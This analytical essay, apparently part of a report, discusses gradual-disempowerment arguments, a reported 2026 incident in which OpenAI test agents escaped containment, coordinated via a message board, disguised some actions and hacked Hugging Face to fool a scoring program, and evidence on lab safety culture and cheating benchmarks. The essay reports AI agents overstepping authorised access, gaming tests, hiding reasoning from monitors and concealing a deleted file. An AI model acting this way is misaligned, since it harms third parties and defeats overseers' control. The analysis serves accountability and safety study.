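Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, made the most detailed criticism of gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge rather than with everyone powerless. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful, superhuman assistants where their decisions were leading. There would be only dozens of these leaders, so they could probably agree to stop. Other people might lose their wages, but owners of capital would still have an income, and AI could invest it for them.

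Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thought it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that were wiser and less selfish than people.

Kulveit replied that an institution's AI will serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority, for example, is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has hardly any say in what it collects. This shows that formal authority can outlast real control, though the comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift.

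Davidson himself gave a better reply when he tried to make the strongest case for the theory. People might not want honest advice. Those who profit from slightly misaligned AI could adopt beliefs that justify using it, and customers could choose assistants that play down distant dangers. Truthful assistants would be available, but most people would ignore them. The GPT-4o update gives this some support because users' approval had encouraged the flattery, but other users soon complained. Honest advisers could prevent a gradual loss of control only if enough people chose them and acted on their advice.

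### Have societies corrected slow harms before?

Davidson also argued that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a related criticism from sociology. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe many kinds of feedback that make matters worse but none that slows the process, so their societies slide into disaster with hardly any opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked resistance. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, English farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. For instance, the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock.

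Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They think AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. They also warn that countries that restrain AI may fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those whose citizens have the least power. Christiano added that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out too much politics, but his historical examples don't show that resistance would work. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. The screenwriters could pressure the studios because the studios needed their work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. If they are right, resistance has its best chance early, while employers and governments still need people.

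### Can anyone test the scenarios?

Davidson complained that the theory is too abstract to assess. He wanted examples of strong incentives to do something disastrous, such as to stop producing food, but the ones he came up with himself seemed weak. Published estimates give little guidance. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result, but no data could currently confirm or refute it.

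Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the real world is complex too, and she recommends monitoring and computer simulations. Monitoring would help, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions about feedback, which are the point in dispute.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how far the handover has gone with figures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money they spend unsupervised. The handover has at least begun. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) describes organisations as rapidly deploying AI agents. The proposed figures would not measure harm, which researchers could test for by checking whether governments become less responsive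 to their citizens where labour's share of income falls. If a government remained just as responsive after a large fall, that would count against the theory.

### What the scenarios imply about carelessness

If these scenarios are plausible, it is not enough for every lab to be careful. Inspectors could examine each company and find nothing wrong while people as a whole were losing control. Any responsibility would then lie mainly with those who can change the conditions for everyone, such as governments acting together. They could hardly claim not to have known, since researchers have published warnings since at least 2019. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. For now, it would therefore be fairer to blame governments for failing to measure how much control is being handed over than for failing to prevent the consequences.

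If these scenarios are implausible, because honest AI would warn people in time or people would resist, most of the remaining danger comes from misaligned systems and from people who use AI to seize power. Those dangers involve identifiable decisions, such as releasing a system without adequate tests, so the care each lab takes matters much more.

Christiano's and Critch's scenarios fall between these two possibilities. Both depend on developers supplying AI systems whose real objectives nobody can check. A developer that knowingly sells such a system for important decisions has arguably made an error, even if a rival would otherwise have sold one.

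## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and its disputed causes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million developers use. The agents copied private source code and obtained credentials for some of the company's live systems. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, and the harm was far from catastrophic. But the agents acted against their developer's intentions for days before anyone at OpenAI knew. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published long accounts of the incident. Observers disagree about whether to blame careless staff, competition or the way labs train their models.

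### Eight weeks of warnings

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It wanted most of the agents to work separately, and many to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving one another notes on an internal service meant only to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but nobody shut the work down.

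On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents used the software service so heavily that it crashed. When staff investigated on 5 July, they found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the route to administrator control and told the software's maker about the flaw. Then they brought up a rebuilt version, which incidentally wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

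By the next day, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. In *What Happened*, a post on his AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had repaired the server but kept training the models that had learned to use the board. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had heard about the breach. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI's staff to look into the tests again. The following day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face and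 realised that both companies were probably investigating the same break-in. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. It had begun stopping the tests on 19 July, but it did not find and shut down the last running version of the models involved until 29 July.

Three groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem before the break-in. The team in May knew that agents were getting onto the internet, the responders in June knew about the message board, and the leaders in July knew that something had taken over an internal service. Warnings had similarly failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

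### OpenAI's own list of causes

OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August together with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI attributes the incident partly to training that had reinforced reward hacking. For instance, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later found that complex cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model most responsible for the break-in.

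The test made matters worse. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and its creators thought some of its tasks might be impossible. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI let some of them reason at far greater length than its products allow. They became more likely to try something out of bounds the longer they worked.

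Three outside researchers investigated the agents' aims, two from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many news stories had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding one another. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

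OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have caught this. It used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning (their chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would have been at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. But by August OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the early July monitors might have missed more.

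The company had switched off other safeguards because it wanted to find out how dangerous its models could be, and testing a model that refuses to attempt a task reveals little about that. This is a fair reason for removing a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but it does not explain the lack of a monitor, which can check a model's output without lowering its score.

OpenAI also blamed weaknesses in how its staff passed on and responded to early warnings. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have". The summary's wording is closer to an admission of fault, and the timeline supports it. An earlier alarm from the monitors would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they received a genuine alarm, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

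### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate but decided what they would cover. The scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The company's investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

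The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them extremely long. They had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors see.

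OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred excerpts. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

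Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that they found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. For a dispute about carelessness, the most serious limit is that neither report explains why OpenAI's staff made the decisions they did. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents rather than the staff. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how they handled the warnings. After the Uber crash, by contrast, the NTSB looked into how often supervisors checked on their operators and why the company had removed the second operator from each car. The public does not know how many similar alerts OpenAI's on-call staff had seen before 27 June,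 or whether they consulted a manager. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents either.

More evidence may emerge. The AI Incident Database records that researchers from Parse published a reconstruction of the agents' activity on 25 September, and that OpenAI said the reconstruction was consistent with activity the company was already investigating. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

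### Sloppiness

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in late July, before either report appeared, that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". ExploitGym tests how well models can break into systems, so he did not find it strange that a model did so. In his view, AI companies know that language models come up with unpredictable plans and usually take care to restrict a model before letting it act alone in such a test, but OpenAI did not take enough care this time.

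Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reached a similar conclusion after the reports came out, but they blame managers more directly. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word suggests that software made the decisions, which could help the company defend itself against investigators. They describe a 64-day series of ordinary operational failures, from the team's observation in May to the last shutdown on 29 July. They place the 1,200 agents on the message board that staff found in June, although Wijk and colleagues counted them on its July replacement. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

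Careful people in the same jobs would probably have prevented the break-in. The best opportunity to do so came between 5 and 7 July. Staff had evidence that something had taken over an internal service, and they had revoked the agents' access to it, so they evidently suspected the agents. Careful leaders would have asked whether anyone had seen the agents do anything like this before, and would have learned about the observation in May and the alert in June. They would then have been very unlikely to restart a test of hacking ability the same week.

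The decision on 27 June is harder to judge because warning signs stand out much more clearly after an accident, as Perrow said of those before Three Mile Island. Someone on call might have thought that an agent probing the network during a hacking test was simply doing the test.

The same staff might also have stopped the agents under different rules. OpenAI now expects anyone who receives one of its most severe alerts about a model's behaviour to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so if a similar rule had covered it, the people on call would have had to stop the test however dangerous they thought it was. Managers are responsible for writing such rules, so the charge of sloppiness applies more to OpenAI's managers than to the staff on duty.

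Newport's claim that nothing surprising had happened is less convincing. When he wrote it, he did not yet know that hundreds of agents had organised themselves, divided the work and recruited newcomers. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her and might be the last major warning people get. Scott Alexander argued in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, that people who play down the case as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. A badly built test environment explains how the agents got out but not why they kept trying.

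### Haste and rivalry

Some people close to OpenAI attribute the carelessness to competition. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* carries an extract from the Financial Times, which spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. They said the company had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic to build the most sophisticated cybersecurity capabilities. Some said OpenAI had received warnings that this approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Staff in testing and security were "freaked out" when it happened, but not surprised.

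Newport relied on the same reporting, so his explanation overlaps with this one. If that reporting is accurate, OpenAI's managers knew about the risk and took it anyway, which is legally closer to recklessness than to negligence.

Outside experts have also blamed speed. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar problem, were moving too fast "to do things well". In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, computer scientist Justin Cappos said competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls their rivals don't use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week after the company's admission, pressing for the quick release of its latest model.

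Whether careful managers in the same race would have done better depends on the precaution, because some would have slowed OpenAI down much more than others. Telling the security leaders what the team had seen in May would have caused almost no delay. Stopping the test in June would have meant losing some days of work. Monitoring uses computing power that the company could otherwise spend on research, and OpenAI says it is now spending significantly more on monitoring. Finding and removing the rewards for cheating before training the models any further would have slowed the company down the most. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger run for longer.

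Competition is therefore a plausible reason for the aggressive training and perhaps for the missing monitors, but it does not explain the failure to pass on a warning well. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams skip precautions because each one slows them down, but a company does not get ahead of its rivals by keeping its security leaders uninformed. Haste could still have contributed indirectly if people were too busy to consider what an odd report meant.

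It is hard to tell whether the same managers would have acted differently without a rival. Several of the Financial Times' sources described the race with Anthropic directly, which is better evidence than anyone had about commercial pressure on Uber's engineers. But the sources are anonymous, and OpenAI does not list competition as a cause. Even a company without rivals might have trained its models aggressively, because more capable models are worth more to customers.

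Different laws might have mattered more. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that safety checks tied to release dates ignore the risks of using powerful models inside a company. European Union law has a similar gap, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and keep their systems secure only once they have put a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI never marketed the model that did most of the damage. Rules like these give a lab strong reasons to be careful just before a release but weaker ones during the preceding months of training and testing.

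### A fault that no lab can yet train away

Others see the incident as a symptom of a technical problem that no lab has solved. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* argues that reinforcement learning naturally tempts models to misbehave. OpenAI reports that reward hacking occurs in all of today's most advanced language models. It says it has fixed the vast majority of cases it has observed, but that some slip through as tasks grow more complex and models more capable.

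The behaviour is difficult to train away partly because developers want something very like it. OpenAI notes that a good agent often finds clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish ingenuity from cheating. Persistence poses the same difficulty. Earlier in July, Altman had endorsed a description of the company's latest model as a rottweiler that would not let go of a problem until it was done. After the incident, he said in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

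If this explanation is right, careful people at any lab would still have ended up with models inclined to cheat, though they might have been able to suppress the behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and found that this could cut the models' tendency to attack systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. Some of the agents in July also refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

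A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a lab runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, applying it to the 700 agents that took part in the attack would have left seven. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that others then used. Better instructions would have made the break-in much less likely, but a lab could not have relied on them alone.

Either the science would have to improve, or the decision to train such agents at all would have to change. Steven Byrnes described the missing science as a missing "manual", and OpenAI could not have produced it by being more conscientious in June. But the company knew that its models cheated and that it could not fully prevent this, which gave it more reason to watch them closely and to stop a test when something looked wrong. The technical explanation therefore doesn't excuse the missed warnings. In *More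 On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz similarly called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", on top of the misalignment.

More care would probably have prevented this break-in, because the agents left many traces and wrote down what they were doing in plain language. But care may not be enough over a long series of tests with better models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The monitors OpenAI now relies on also have a limit, since they work only as long as models reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

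### Similar incidents at other labs

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, both Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI's carelessness does not fully explain the incident.

Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI's admission and found several cases. *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (Mowshowitz) describes one in which Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was real and carried on, and another in which an unreleased model stopped after realising the same thing. Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's, did not notice at first. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. That case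 is especially hard to blame on the habits of a single company, because a government institute was also involved.

The evidence about Google is less specific. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which presumably include Google, but most may have been much milder than an attack on another company.

The July attack was one of several incidents involving OpenAI. According to Attack Surface AI, the day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it reported pausing access to a different internal model that had got around the company's controls in similar but less serious ways. An anonymous insider said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". By November, Nguyen and colleagues had counted at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that other companies or outside researchers had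 disclosed. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page updated through September, OpenAI still called the July attack the most severe activity of this kind that it had identified.

These cases show that agents from several labs will attack real systems under test conditions, so something the labs have in common must be part of the cause. It could be the training method, or haste, since the labs are racing one another. It could also be carelessness across the industry, since a precaution can be reasonable even if no lab takes it. Mowshowitz favors this last explanation. He thinks OpenAI is "not uniquely bad" and that every lab falls short of what an outsider would consider the bare minimum.

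The number of known incidents is also a poor measure of how careful each lab is. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them, and a lab that never searched its records would appear to have a better history. The severity of the incidents and how staff responded are more informative. Models' shared tendency to cheat can explain why several labs had incidents, but not why OpenAI let a test continue after an alert in June and restarted testing within days of an apparent takeover in July. Those decisions are the best evidence of carelessness at OpenAI in particular. Investigators would need to know how another lab's staff responded to similar warnings, including the many that led to nothing, to establish whether that lab would have made better decisions.

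## Evidence on safety culture in AI labs

OpenAI let a test continue after a genuine alert in June 2026 and restarted testing soon after an apparent takeover in July. Those decisions reveal a good deal about one company in one summer, but a culture consists of habits, and it takes many decisions to establish a habit. An outsider judging a lab's safety culture could ask:

- **Who can stop a release?** If a safety team can only advise, its influence depends on managers who may already have set a launch date.
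- **Does bad news travel upward?** The people who find a problem are seldom the people who decide what to do about it.
- **What happens to people who object?** A lab may promote them, ignore them or push them out, and their colleagues will notice which.
- **Who loses when resources run short?** Any lab can afford safety research while it has computing power to spare.

Labs publish little about these things, so outsiders have to piece the answers together from sources of uneven quality.

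| Source | Value as evidence of culture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff, past or present | High, if they describe specific events | People who speak out may not be typical, and some go on to work for a rival |
| Anonymous leaks | Moderate | Readers cannot tell how many colleagues agree |
| Published policy | Moderate for who holds formal power, low for how they use it | A company can ignore it or rewrite it |
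| Outside scoring | Moderate | Reviewers see mainly what companies disclose |
| Tests of models | Low | A model's behaviour has many causes besides its developer's habits |

A lab's published safety tests can also mislead. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that these tests may not have reflected how labs actually use their models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Labs often run their newest models internally before much safety testing and with some safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that safeguards were missing when their models attacked other companies during tests. A lab could therefore publish careful tests of its products and still be careless in its own research.

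### Departures and closed teams at OpenAI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both team leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that the team had never received its promised share. Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

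Leike's complaint about computing power is the most useful part of his statement because it concerns a specific promise that anyone with the company's records could check, and Altman did not dispute it in his reply. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, which is a reason to be cautious about his broader judgment of a competitor's culture, but it hardly affects his claim about computing power.

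Many others who left OpenAI without criticizing it may still have been unhappy with the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to disparage it, and threatened in its documents to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. When Vox exposed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreement.

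OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when its leaders left and moved the remaining members to other research groups. In October 2024 it closed a second team, AGI Readiness, as the team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving. Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. In February 2026 the company disbanded a third, much smaller group, Mission Alignment, which had promoted OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. A spokesperson described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

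A company can close a safety team without doing less safety work. Specialists who sit with the engineers may catch more problems than specialists in a separate department. But a separate team has a leader who can argue for its budget and whose job is to object, and a company can easily lose that role when the team's members scatter. The Superalignment team's closure looks worse than the other two because there is evidence that the team was short of resources beforehand.

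OpenAI's board also set up a safety committee in May 2024. Altman was a member at first but left that September, when OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release. This gives someone other than the chief executive formal power to hold back a release. How much that power matters depends on whether the committee learns of problems in time and is willing to act on them.

### Rivals' criticism of xAI

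In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without publishing any account of its safety tests. A day earlier, xAI's chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices, but said they at least tested their models and wrote up the results.

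xAI apologised for the messages and blamed a change to the code around the model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI whose work on organisational failure draws on Perrow, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It published a short report on the model's safety that August.

Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, and Barak said this had made him reluctant to comment, but anyone could see that the documentation was missing. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had done some tests and failed to publish the results, which is a smaller lapse than not testing. Publishing them would have taken little time, so the pressure to release quickly is a weak excuse. Other labs under similar pressure usually published theirs, though Google had also been weeks late with its report on a major model that spring.

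### Warnings from staff in 2026

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they said would take safety more seriously, and until recently few people had left Anthropic with public warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned with such a warning on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly".

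Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic fell short for different reasons. He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected everyone else to be less responsible. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but did not think any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

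Two people still at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Marks, who had criticised xAI the year before, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

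Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Hubinger admitted that his employer has no plan for the problem it was founded to solve, and he did so while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. His admission is hard to reconcile with some sceptics' view that such warnings are advertising because they make the product seem all-powerful.

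Hubinger and Marks evidently did not expect Anthropic to punish them for speaking under their own names, which is a good sign about how the company treats objectors. Their statements are less reassuring, because they suggest that a lab can tolerate open disagreement without changing what it does.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on anonymous interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other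 employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

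Mills's report is good evidence that staff are worried but weaker evidence of a bad culture. Her sources include people outside the companies, and "many employees" could be a small share of a large workforce. A lab where nobody argued about such models would be more alarming. The companies had not released the models at the time of the report, so the objections may have had an effect. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased, and a lab can debate whether to sell a model while running it carelessly.

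The witnesses also disagree about how seriously senior staff take the risks. Several of Mills's sources felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, whereas Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". They may have had different companies in mind, or Marks may have meant senior researchers. An executive could also worry about superintelligence in general but know little about a specific recent alert.

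### The AI Safety Index

Testimony is hard to compare across companies because each witness knows only one or two of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on the same 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks, collected evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A panel of seven experts then graded each company in six areas against fixed standards. The average of their grades determines the overall score, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. The table gives the overall results and the three areas most relevant to culture and long-term danger.

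| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F |
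| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | F |

The Index's recommendations to each company are more informative about culture than its grades. The Index recommends that OpenAI stop letting executives override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

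The criticism of Meta shows why policy alone is poor evidence of safety culture. If a company tells staff they may report concerns and then enforces an agreement that silences a critic, its employees will probably learn more from the enforcement than from the policy.

The Index's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so it excludes the break-in at Hugging Face and everything the labs disclosed afterwards. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern governance, so a company can improve its score considerably by publishing more. Openness is part of a good safety culture, but a secretive lab might still be careful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

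The grades also depend heavily on the panel's judgement, which outsiders cannot examine closely because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition but this time fell 0.02 points short of the 2.3 needed for one. Without the individual grades, outsiders cannot tell whether such a gap reflects a real difference or one strict reviewer. The panel includes David Krueger and Stuart Russell, who have argued for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to the news list on the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The campaign gives the institute a reason to find the companies' voluntary efforts inadequate.

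That bias would probably lower all the scores, so it weakens the claim that every lab is failing more than it weakens the ranking. The large differences between labs are believable because they rest on facts that others can check, such as whether a company has published a safety framework. Small differences, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are weak evidence.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

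Another way to compare labs is to test their models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and never reported it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models that Gray Swan's researchers have tested.

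| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

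At first sight, Gray Swan's results are strong evidence against a purely structural explanation. All these companies compete and all train their models by reinforcement learning, yet one model cheats almost eighty times as often as another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The pressures that lead models to cheat may be common to the whole industry, but Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can do a lot about how often their models cheat.

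These results don't show that the developers with honest models have better safety cultures. Two of Google DeepMind's models are 55 percentage points apart, while the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are within about 7 points of each other. A company's habits are unlikely to change that much between products, so the differences within a company must come largely from something else, such as a model's size, its training data or how recently its developers learned to suppress cheating.

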